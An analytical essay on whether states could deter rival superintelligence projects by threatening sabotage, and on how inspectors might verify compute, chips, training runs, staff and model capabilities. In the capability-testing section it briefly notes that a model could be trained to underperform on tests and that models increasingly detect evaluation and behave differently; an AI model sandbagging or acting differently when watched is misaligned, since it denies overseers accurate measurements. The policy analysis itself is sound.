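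Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has seemed eager to test the threshold. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a similar example. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that its incursions would always go unpunished.

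In both examples, only the threshold is vague, since everyone can see a blackout and radar can track a jet. With an intelligence recursion, the facts are uncertain too. Two governments could agree on a precise definition of autonomous AI research and still disagree about whether it was happening in a particular building. Strategic ambiguity doesn't help a state that cannot tell whether its rival has done what it wants to deter.

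MIRI also finds the plan for obtaining transparency circular, because a state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI projects until its rival opened its data centres to inspection. MIRI says this seems unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

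Iraq is a partial precedent. The American threat to invade got inspectors into the country in 2002, but their findings did not satisfy the American government, and Iraq was far weaker than either the United States or China. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with the intelligence that spies can already gather and use deterrence to build cooperation. This approach is not strictly circular, but at first states would be basing their threats on the same intelligence that inspections are meant to improve.

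MIRI would set the red line much earlier. States would try to deter the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which are easier to see than research inside a company. This would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, and a state could also end up attacking data centres that nobody had yet used for anything dangerous.

### How much sabotage would achieve

Even if a state sees a rival's project in time, the threat of sabotage deters the rival only if it makes starting the project a bad choice. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that it would. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as arguing that a state that gives up its programme ends up about as badly off as one that loses it to sabotage, so the state might as well try.

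The worked example of states A and B can quantify this objection. With no false alarms, a strike that left B with 0.3 had to follow at least 54% of the time that B built in order to deter it. Suppose instead that sabotage destroys only the project and leaves B with 0.95, which is 0.05 less than it gets by abstaining because of the wasted money. Success is still worth 1.8 to B, and B now loses so little if sabotaged that it does better by building unless sabotage succeeds more than 94% of the time.

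MIRI thinks real sabotage would fall far short of this. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restart from an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. AI hardware is spread over many sites and operators, and a company could stop an attack from spreading by cutting the power. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers can rebuild data centres and move training elsewhere.

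MIRI also reports that in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret. Both sides slowed down but kept building, and the writer had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development. MIRI calls this a limited sample, and players also know that nobody will die. Still, the exercises suggest an outcome that the debate tends to neglect, in which sabotage becomes routine and the race continues more slowly.

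Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research. It might also switch to less alarming methods if rivals tied their threats to a recursion. If it ignored several warnings and fortified its programme anyway, other states would have confirmation of its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that any state would continue racing under these conditions.

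Those next steps would probably have to go beyond disrupting the project. MIRI distinguishes *deterrence by denial*, which makes an act likely to fail, from *deterrence by punishment*, which makes the actor worse off even if the act succeeds. Denial is usually less dangerous, but it works poorly when it can only delay something as valuable as lasting dominance. A state that wanted a stronger deterrent would therefore have to threaten punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. In the example, this means reducing B's value after an attack from 0.95 towards 0.3. That makes deterrence much easier to achieve, but it also makes any attack far more likely to start a war.

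### Whether a state would dare

A state can also deter sabotage. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They also note that most people regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that attitude to change once governments understand the stakes, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description better fits a state pursuing total dominance, and that sabotage in response is self-defence.

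Sabotage could include stealing a rival's model without destroying it. One defender of MAIM, in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, counted such theft as arguably a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft would be easier to order than a missile strike and less likely to start a war, but it would leave two states with the dangerous system instead of one.

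Delaney has tried to put numbers on the whole argument, for the case in which the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack American AI projects effectively enough to delay them by at least six months, by means ranging from cyberattacks to nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25% for the outcome MAIM predicts. The same figures imply the probabilities of the other outcomes:

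| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States presses on | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

These estimates are one researcher's guesses, and the result is sensitive to modest changes in them. Raising each of the three by ten percentage points lifts the final estimate to 39%, and lowering each by ten reduces it to 15%. The third row deserves more attention than the final estimate because it describes a nuclear power that has suffered serious attacks and decided not to give way. By Delaney's estimates, this would happen after two in five successful sabotage campaigns.

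Some RAND researchers would rather not rely on such threats at all. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry better able to survive an attack. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice to leave projects vulnerable.

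### A rival with nuclear weapons

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania, contains conflicting views on the dangers of the race. It defines AGI in several ways, mostly as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. One contributor, James Fearon, has a bargaining theory of war that explains why a declining state might strike. He doubts that AGI would cause the kind of decline that matters most, because he expects the United States and China to remain able to destroy each other.

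Fearon argues that AGI would not make possible a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against its missiles. The attacker would need complete success in an operation it could never test under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its command systems off computer networks, or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Even if AGI made a state far richer and stronger in conventional weapons, that state could not safely invade such a rival. Fearon worries more that AGI could help small groups make weapons of mass destruction or turn a society against itself.

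If leaders shared this view, most of the case for a preventive strike would disappear. A state that lost the race would become poorer and less influential than the winner, but its nuclear weapons would still protect it from conquest. Delaney adds that a state strong enough to defeat any rival might still consider victory too damaging to itself, for instance because a few surviving warheads could reach its cities. In Powell's model, the expected damage of a later war protects the weaker side in the same way.

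But leaders may not share Fearon's view. Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology. If they fear that a rival will soon be able to disarm them, they might attack even if disarming them is technically impossible. Rendall and his co-authors make the same point about unjustified worries, and Brundage warns that the pressure to strike could become overwhelming even when information is incomplete. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) treats the argument for MAIM as an example of hype about military AI. On Mueller's account, such hype could be dangerous if decision-makers believe it.

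The RAND paper *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. The newsletter Import AI, which quotes the paper, describes a dilemma for government advisers, because explaining how powerful AI might become could also make an attack more likely.

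These beliefs closely match the terms of Powell's condition for preventive war. Growth and military advantage determine how far power shifts, and the expected speed determines how much time is left for concessions. If the first state's lead would not last, a rival could wait for it to fade. Verification can directly inform only some of these beliefs. Inspectors might report how fast a programme was advancing, but they could not say whether a successful programme would defeat a nuclear deterrent, because nobody has seen that happen.

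Fear of a future disarming strike makes waiting look worse, but it doesn't make attacking now look any safer, because the rival's nuclear weapons still work. This may be why Burdette and Demelash (2025), in their working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge preventive war unlikely in absolute terms, even though they accept for the sake of argument that AGI might transform the balance of power. They reached this judgement by identifying variables that shape the risk and applying them to three scenarios, not by measuring how often such wars occur.

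Burdette and Demelash also think a preventive war is more likely after the first AGI appears, when the state that has it might attack to keep others from getting it, than before, when a state might attack to stop it from appearing. The state with AGI might have better cyberweapons and defences, which would plausibly reduce its losses in a war, and it would no longer have to guess whether the technology was worth fighting over. The debate over MAIM mostly concerns the laggard's decision to sabotage the leader, so it may overlook the more dangerous period. The nuclear precedent is mildly reassuring, because the United States had a monopoly on the bomb until 1949 and didn't attack the Soviet Union to preserve it.

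### Is uncertainty or speed the greater danger?

Without verification, states would remain unsure of each other's progress for as long as the race lasted. Sarah Kreps considers this period of uncertainty the main danger and wants to shorten it. She starts from the *security dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of how one state's efforts to protect itself can frighten others. If the others can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones, they assume the worst and respond in kind. AI makes the dilemma worse because outsiders can't count much of the progress, which is in data, code and private computing clusters. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

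Kreps thinks a finished AGI could even help keep the peace. It might simulate the effects of a blockade or sanctions and predict for leaders how a rival would interpret them. Governments and companies could build their own simulators and agree on common methods for testing them, without giving up control of their systems. Kreps concedes that such a system could be wrong and that leaders might trust it too much. Two governments would also have to accept a forecast that one of them disliked, and the American response to the inspectors in Iraq gives little reason to expect that.

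Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, sees speed itself as the danger and argues that competition already makes companies cut corners. They once delayed the release of some models for many months, but by 2025 they were describing outside tests that lasted days or weeks. Three leading companies had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so. The Cold War became somewhat stable only after governments had spent years developing ideas about deterrence and ways to talk to each other, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. Automated weapons could also escalate a fight before any leader understood it.

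Part of the disagreement is about dates. Kreps, writing in 2025, assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. A murky period that lasts a generation would give states many chances to misjudge each other, so shortening it could be worth some risk. If it will last only a few years anyway, hurrying gains little and leaves less time to prepare.

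Kreps's argument and Powell's model address different causes of war. Kreps's argument concerns private information, and faster progress might reduce that problem by replacing rumours with facts. But better information doesn't solve a commitment problem, which in Powell's model gets worse when power shifts faster.

Kreps's case for speed also depends on openness. She assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results and signs of how much computing power each developer uses, and she recommends acceleration only with "structured transparency". Brundage likewise wants common safety standards and a way to verify compliance. Neither argument supports a race that is both fast and secret, which would combine the dangers each of them describes.

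### Acting on a worst-case guess

Uncertainty can also make states cautious. In the first example of states A and B, A put the danger at 30% and held back because it lacked proof. MIRI observes that deep uncertainty about superintelligence could either make leaders cautious or push them towards worst-case assumptions. Which response prevails depends partly on whether a state that waits too long could still recover. If it could, doubt is a reason to wait. If it might permanently lose the ability to respond, its leaders have to plan for the earliest date that could happen, even if they think a later date is more likely.

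To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose A's best guess is that sabotage will stop working against B's project in 12 months, A's estimation errors follow a normal distribution, and A will accept a 5% chance of acting too late. If inspections let A estimate the date with a standard deviation of two months, it can wait about 8.7 months. If A has only spies and the standard deviation is six months, it must act within about 2.1 months. Without inspections, the two states lose about six and a half months in which they might have negotiated or A might have learned that B was harmless.

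Acting early also means acting on weaker evidence, and states are more willing to do this when the first steps carry little risk for them. In the worked example, when a strike did less harm to A, A attacked at lower levels of suspicion and more of its attacks hit an innocent rival. If covert sabotage reliably stopped a dangerous project and was worth 0.8 to A, instead of the 0.5 it got from a strike, A would use it whenever the chance of danger was above 22%. At that level of suspicion, seven in every nine attacks would hit a project that posed no such threat. Assuming that sabotage works makes it more attractive in this example, but a state that expected it to fail half the time might try it more often.

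A state whose ordinary commercial project had been attacked would have reason to hide and fortify the next one. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could adopt this as a deliberate policy, hardening its data centres, making its progress hard to judge and threatening massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call the policy risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination. It would leave China with even less information and therefore an earlier worst-case date. Delaney expects that even if both governments had agreed to restrain themselves, each would feel pressure to break the agreement first if they had no way to check compliance.

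An attacker also learns very little from covert sabotage. If tampering makes a training run fail, the attacker cannot see what the finished model would have done, and the victim has no reason to explain. The attacker may therefore never find out that it hit a harmless project, and could make the same mistake again.

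## What could inspectors see of a programme nearing superintelligence?

A government that wanted to avoid sabotaging a harmless project would need to know a programme's *capacity* (how much its chips can do), its *activity* (what they are doing) and its *nearness* to superintelligence. Capacity is the easiest to observe, since it consists largely of buildings, power lines and chips. Nearness is the hardest to observe, but a decision to strike depends mostly on it.

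How much a government can see also depends on access. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, distinguish methods that need little or no access to the suspected country, methods that need its approval, and methods that depend on rules about advanced hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, assume that developers declare their large-scale work. Inspectors then have to confirm four things:

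- The developer did the work it declared.
- That work followed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no undeclared data centres.

A state that wants to cheat can target the check it is most likely to evade, so the regime is roughly as strong as its weakest check.

### Buildings and electricity

Large data centres are hard to hide because their chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection gets harder as a site shrinks. It measures size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the performance of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which is unusual for a building that may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings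 smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container.

The estimate that satellites can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis, which used an image classifier by Joshua Clymer. The classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. Intelligence agencies may do better.

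Electricity records are a weaker clue. A 10 MW site uses power at a steady rate day and night, which its utility would notice. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills do the same, and somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide already use more than 10 MW. Inspectors would also need the suspected government to hand over the records, and a site with its own generators wouldn't appear in them.

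Koopmanschap and Barten think a government would struggle to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. Hiding a site in one way may expose it in another. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre, which satellites would miss. Few companies know how to build one, so the government might have to hire one of them, and the company's employees could reveal the project.

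Even a perfect map of data centres would show a programme's capacity but not what that capacity is used for, because a site that trains new models looks much the same from above as one that answers customers' questions. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect satellites and spies to reveal the broad features of a rival's programme, such as its investment in chips and power. They do not expect these methods to give reliable, continuing access to what every data centre is computing.

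### Counting chips

Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre because few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that tracking is feasible today and that governments could halt production at any factory they couldn't monitor. They think a secret factory for leading AI chips would be too large and complex to build in the next few years.

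Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but it has identified the sites of only about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would reduce the 4.5 million chips without a known owner to about a million, which could still allow for a very large hidden cluster. A chip's owner may also not be its user, as when Chinese firms rent chips overseas.

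Whether a hidden cluster could break an agreement depends on the limit the states have set. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals to cap the compute in a training run, one at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The table shows how long a cluster would take to reach each cap if every chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated maximum.

| Chips in the cluster | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
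|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

With a cap of 10²⁴, a violator could break the agreement within a month using a site too small for satellites to pick out. With a cap of 10²⁷, a violator would need about 100,000 chips for most of a year, which would be much harder to hide. But the higher cap would let developers who complied use a thousand times more compute, and the models they trained might already be dangerous.

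### Records of training runs

Inspectors could check what the chips in a declared data centre are doing. The developer would supply a record of each training run, including its code, its data and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the run on computers they trust and check whether the results approximately matched.

A match suggests that the declared run took place, but the chips may have done other work too. Baker and colleagues would use sensors to detect such work. If the chips draw more power or take longer than the declared run needs, some of them may be doing other work. Network taps would record samples of the data passing between chips. Security features inside the chips could also issue signed certificates of what each one ran.

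All of these methods have gaps. A developer might forge the record of a run it never carried out, and researchers are still developing tests that would catch this. Inspectors can't read encrypted traffic from network taps unless they have the key. Sensors are imprecise. If they can account for the work of 100,000 chips only to within 5%, the developer could hide the work of 5,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in about six days.

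Developers will not want to show their code and data to a rival. Harack and colleagues propose that each data centre produce *cryptographic commitments*, short strings that fix what the data were without revealing them. The developer would later submit the data to a neutral data centre that the two states had built and secured together. Computers there would check the data against the strings to confirm that nobody had altered them, test whether the run followed the rules, and release only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Even so, inspectors would learn some details of a data centre that could help an attacker.

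Training records show inspectors what training a programme has carried out. A very large run is a reason to expect a more capable model, but even with a complete and honest record, an inspector could predict the model's abilities no better than its developers can.

### Compute used for research

Inspectors looking for the start of an intelligence explosion would also want to know how much compute goes into research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the innovations in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these innovations took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

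However, ideas that work in small experiments often fail in larger ones, and the benefit of some of the most important advances depends on the scale of the training run. A secret programme would therefore probably need bigger experiments at some point, which would make it easier to find. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code of large training runs on monitored chips and look for new methods. A team that invented a method in secret would then have trouble using it on the largest clusters.

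Inspectors could also run automated classifiers on users' requests to AI systems and the systems' answers. Many AI companies already do this to catch prohibited uses. But users could disguise their requests, and AI research looks much like other programming. A company whose AI systems write and test code all day might be developing accounting software or a better training algorithm. Running a trained system also takes fewer chips than training it, so the system could do research on an undeclared cluster.

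Inspectors could still learn something from how a developer divides its compute between research and other work. If it moved most of its chips from serving customers to running experiments, a rival would have good reason to ask why. But there is no public consensus on how much a shortage of compute slows AI research, so the amount of compute used for research would be a poor guide to how soon the research might succeed.

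### Staff and algorithms

Inspectors could interview staff to learn things they couldn't learn from chips. A researcher might know that a model has started to do most of the laboratory's research, or that managers have hidden a project. Governments could also reward staff who come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and Scher notes that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He would also place full-time auditors in high-risk laboratories, as the US nuclear regulator has done at power plants since 1978.

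Large teams find it hard to keep secrets. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists leave out many people who might notice a violation, such as data centre staff. A government could instead use a small, carefully vetted team and watch it closely. It could also hide an important algorithm much more easily than a building, since the algorithm may be an idea that one person can remember.

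Automation weakens this signal as the danger grows. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. According to the Institute for Progress, they claimed that the companies were close to fully automating their research. If they are right, a secret programme may soon need very few researchers who could report it. Developers could train AI systems to report violations, as Baker and colleagues suggest. A government planning a violation could remove that training, but whoever removed it could report the government.

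Informants can also be wrong. A researcher who sincerely believes superintelligence is a year away may be overexcited, and a large reward could attract invented reports.

### Testing the model

Inspectors could test a model's abilities directly. If an agreement limited both compute and research, models should stop improving, so Scher proposes that outside evaluators look for gains the declared work can't explain. Testing would miss a model that its developer kept secret, and a developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently. Scher concludes that test results could justify further investigation but not prove a violation.

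Tests also offer limited reassurance because they can reveal a dangerous ability but can't establish that a model lacks one. When a model fails to solve a problem, evaluators don't know whether better prompting, extra tools or further training would have let it succeed.

Evaluators already struggle to measure the most capable models, even with the developers' cooperation. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that its current tasks do not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. It put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. An inspector using the same tasks could not have told whether a rival's model was slightly or far beyond that limit.

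The companies publish their own measures of automated research, which come closer to what a rival would want to know. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its Claude models "lead" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. But Anthropic chose the definition, its own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), announced an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to complete. The two measures can't easily be converted into each other, so two governments could not use them to compare the companies' progress.

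A company that knew its figure might provoke sabotage would also have a reason to understate it, while one raising money might overstate it. At present these figures are useful mainly because they show how fast, by its own account, a programme can change. If two states had set a limit of 25%, Anthropic would have gone from well below it to above it in six months.

### How soon the tools could be ready

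Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort, or "within a few years" as they put it elsewhere in the report. They are less confident about detecting and responding to AI emergencies, which they rate as impossible to verify today and only a "maybe" after five years. Their forecast already assumes that developers will be able to train models across many small data centres and that algorithms will improve quickly, but it also depends on governments wanting verification enough to pay for it and accept the intrusion.

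They also hope to move quickly by using *confidential computing*, a security feature that some leading AI chips already have. It lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. Baker and colleagues are more sceptical, because they expect skilled attackers could break current versions. They cite 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in comparable features of Intel and AMD chips in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

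The two groups differ less over separate devices, such as sensors and network taps. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy some of them in as little as several months, but admit that the cost and time needed to deploy them everywhere are unknown. Baker and colleagues point out that precise measurements could require one device per chip, so millions in total. The most powerful network taps would also require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips. Both groups could be right if the first devices took months and full coverage took years.

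Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use now, and Scher thinks they would be the easiest methods to start, along with interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Most of the 28 methods Scher lists have some precedent, but a precedent may be weaker than it sounds. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever used this power.

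All these assessments are expert judgement. Baker and colleagues based theirs on published research and 18 interviews. The defences they describe are plausible, but engineers have mostly not built them or tried to defeat them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* dates the field to a paper published a month before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, so researchers have had much less time to find mistakes than they have had in nuclear verification. They have also had little funding. In 2024, funders gave $4.1 million for research on one family of verification devices, less than the price of 150 H100 chips at $30,000 each.

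Koopmanschap and Barten are confident that inspectors could control a declared site, because in the worst case they could cut its power. But they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A state about to win the race might tell the inspectors to leave.

### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

In an essay for AI Frontiers, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that these difficulties undermine Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state could miss a rival's breakthrough until it was too late, or mistake ordinary activity for a breakthrough and attack. He imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

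Arnold thinks supporters of the proposal pay too much attention to chips, compute and data centres, because progress can also come from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025. It cost considerably less to develop than leading American models and reportedly surprised officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations.

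The example supports only part of his argument. Outsiders misjudged how much DeepSeek could do with its chips, and they could make the same mistake about a more dangerous model. R1 therefore shows that knowing a programme's capacity is not enough to judge its progress. The 2026 evidence from METR and Anthropic strengthens this point, since the people closest to the models also find progress hard to measure. But Baker and colleagues note that even after R1, leading developers still needed thousands of specialised chips, so the example doesn't show that a state could build superintelligence on a cluster too small to find.

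Arnold also worries that developers will spread their work over many sites, which intelligence agencies would struggle to watch. Baker and colleagues think that tracking chips from the factory and encouraging whistleblowers could still work, because a programme spread over many sites needs as many chips as one at a single site, and possibly more accomplices. Their argument is weaker for a programme that uses ordinary consumer hardware, which nobody plans to track.

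The signals fail in different ways:

| Signal | What it shows | What inspectors might miss | What might cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power | Capacity | Small, disguised or self-powered sites | Cloud services and cryptocurrency mines |
| Chip counts | Capacity | Older, smuggled or rented chips | Commercial stockpiling |
| Training records | Activity | Work within the sensors' margin of error | Faults and inefficient code |
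| Research compute | Activity | Experiments on a few chips | Ordinary software development |
| Staff and algorithms | Activity, sometimes nearness | Small teams and automated research | Mistaken or invented reports |
| Capability tests | Nearness, imperfectly | Secret models and deliberate failure | Skill at the test that doesn't carry over to real work |

Combining signals helps, but the states have to decide how many must be positive before they raise an alarm. Suppose three signals each detect 60% of real programmes and wrongly flag 10% of innocent ones, and that their errors are independent. If any one positive signal is enough, inspectors catch 94% of real programmes but accuse 27% of innocent ones. If they require at least two, they catch 65% of real programmes and accuse about 3% of innocent ones, which is better on both counts than using one signal alone.

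Detection methods would probably not be independent when used on a real programme. Baker and colleagues call their methods "largely independent", which seems reasonable for technical faults. But a government that keeps a project small makes it harder to find through satellites, electricity records and informants alike. The combined detection rate would then be lower than this calculation suggests, while innocent companies would still set off alarms for unrelated reasons.

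### Where to set the threshold

A useful threshold would be crossed early enough for a rival to act, but not by ordinary businesses. MIRI's proposed red line, the concentration of chips in large data centres, would give early warning. But leading developers were already using clusters of close to hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, so a state that treated every such cluster as a bid for dominance would be accusing most of the industry.

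Hendrycks's red line, the intelligence recursion, is closer to the danger and more specific, but inspectors would have to read a company's code and trust its records to know whether it had crossed the line. Inspectors can see a data centre before a model is trained there, but evaluators can check a limit on tested capability only once the model exists, when its developer may already be using it.

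An agreed cap on the size of training runs would make a large run easier to interpret. Without a cap, a run of 10²⁶ operations could be a normal commercial project. If the two states had agreed on a cap of 10²⁵, every company would know to stay below it, and a run ten times larger would need an explanation. Inspectors could then look for a breach, which they have some prospect of measuring, even if nobody could say how close the programme was to superintelligence. However, the cap would also stop some harmless projects, and states that want to keep racing would not accept it.

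The cap would also have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. With each reduction, a smaller cluster is enough to break the rules, and eventually that cluster is too small to find. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of a regime do, and Baker and colleagues doubt that any limit on compute can last indefinitely. A compute threshold that is both early and specific may therefore be possible for a while, if states agree on one before the models they fear can run on hardware that nobody can track.

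## Does the access that reassures a rival also help it attack?

Inspectors would need close access to check any limit two states agreed on, and what they saw could help their own government plan an attack. A state that is keeping its promises may therefore refuse inspectors, which leaves its rival unable to tell whether that state is hiding a violation or a weakness.

### Too little access or too much

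Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states pay for arms races when they could agree on the same balance of forces and save the money. They find the usual answer, fear of cheating, incomplete because an honest state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors look everywhere. They conclude that states refuse such inspections because inspectors would see more than whether the state is complying.

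Their model applies to states A and B from the earlier examples. In each round, A either starts a costly conflict (the model treats a war and an arms race alike) or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to invest in new weapons. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B has admitted inspectors.

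Without a deal, B invests, because a stronger B can demand a larger share, and A may respond with war or by arming too. A deal saves both sides these costs. A can give B part of the saving as a reward for not arming, and withdraw the reward if it catches B. B can be relied on to comply if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

S is the total saving, δ reduces the value of later rounds, and G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it. The term in brackets is the chance that A finds out, either because B succeeds and shows its new strength or because A detects the attempt. The lowest τ that satisfies this condition is the *transparency requirement*.

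Access may also improve A's prospects in a war. A can then attack using what it has learned, and B can expel the inspectors and arm openly. Peace must be worth at least as much as these two options combined, or no division of its benefits can satisfy both states. This *security requirement* limits how much access A can have.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the minimum can exceed the maximum. Let δ be 0.9, so that lasting peace is worth 10 in total. A war now would leave A with 5 and B with 3. An investment costs B 0.2 and has a 20% chance of success in each round. Success would raise B's value to 9. A's spies and satellites detect 20% of attempts. The table shows what happens if better detection also shifts some of the value of a war from B to A.

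| Shift for each extra 10 points of detection | Minimum detection | Maximum detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | No limit |
| 0.2 | 41% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 40% |

In the bottom row, inspectors good enough to deter cheating would make B so vulnerable that no deal could hold.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if access does not shift the balance of power, some deal is always possible, even if B could quickly build a decisive weapon and A could respond only slowly. Their proof assumes that enough access makes detection certain, which may not hold for superintelligence, because inspectors of an AI programme might see everything and still be unable to judge how close it was to success. They also assume that B regains its former security once it expels the inspectors. But A would keep any floor plan or stolen AI model, so B has more reason to refuse access than they allow for.

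### Agreements that failed, and one that succeeded

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the shipyard. They never agreed to limit armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors because a factory making civil aircraft could switch to bombers. Such checks were technically feasible, since Allied inspectors had managed them in Germany after the First World War, but Britain feared what inspectors would find on its own soil. Its stocks of war material had run so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If inspectors had revealed this, France might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

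Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most disputed case. They draw on work by Gregory Koblentz to argue that Saddam obstructed inspectors to protect himself from a coup. The office that concealed his weapons programmes also guarded him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. However, Saddam told his American interrogator that he had feared Iran.

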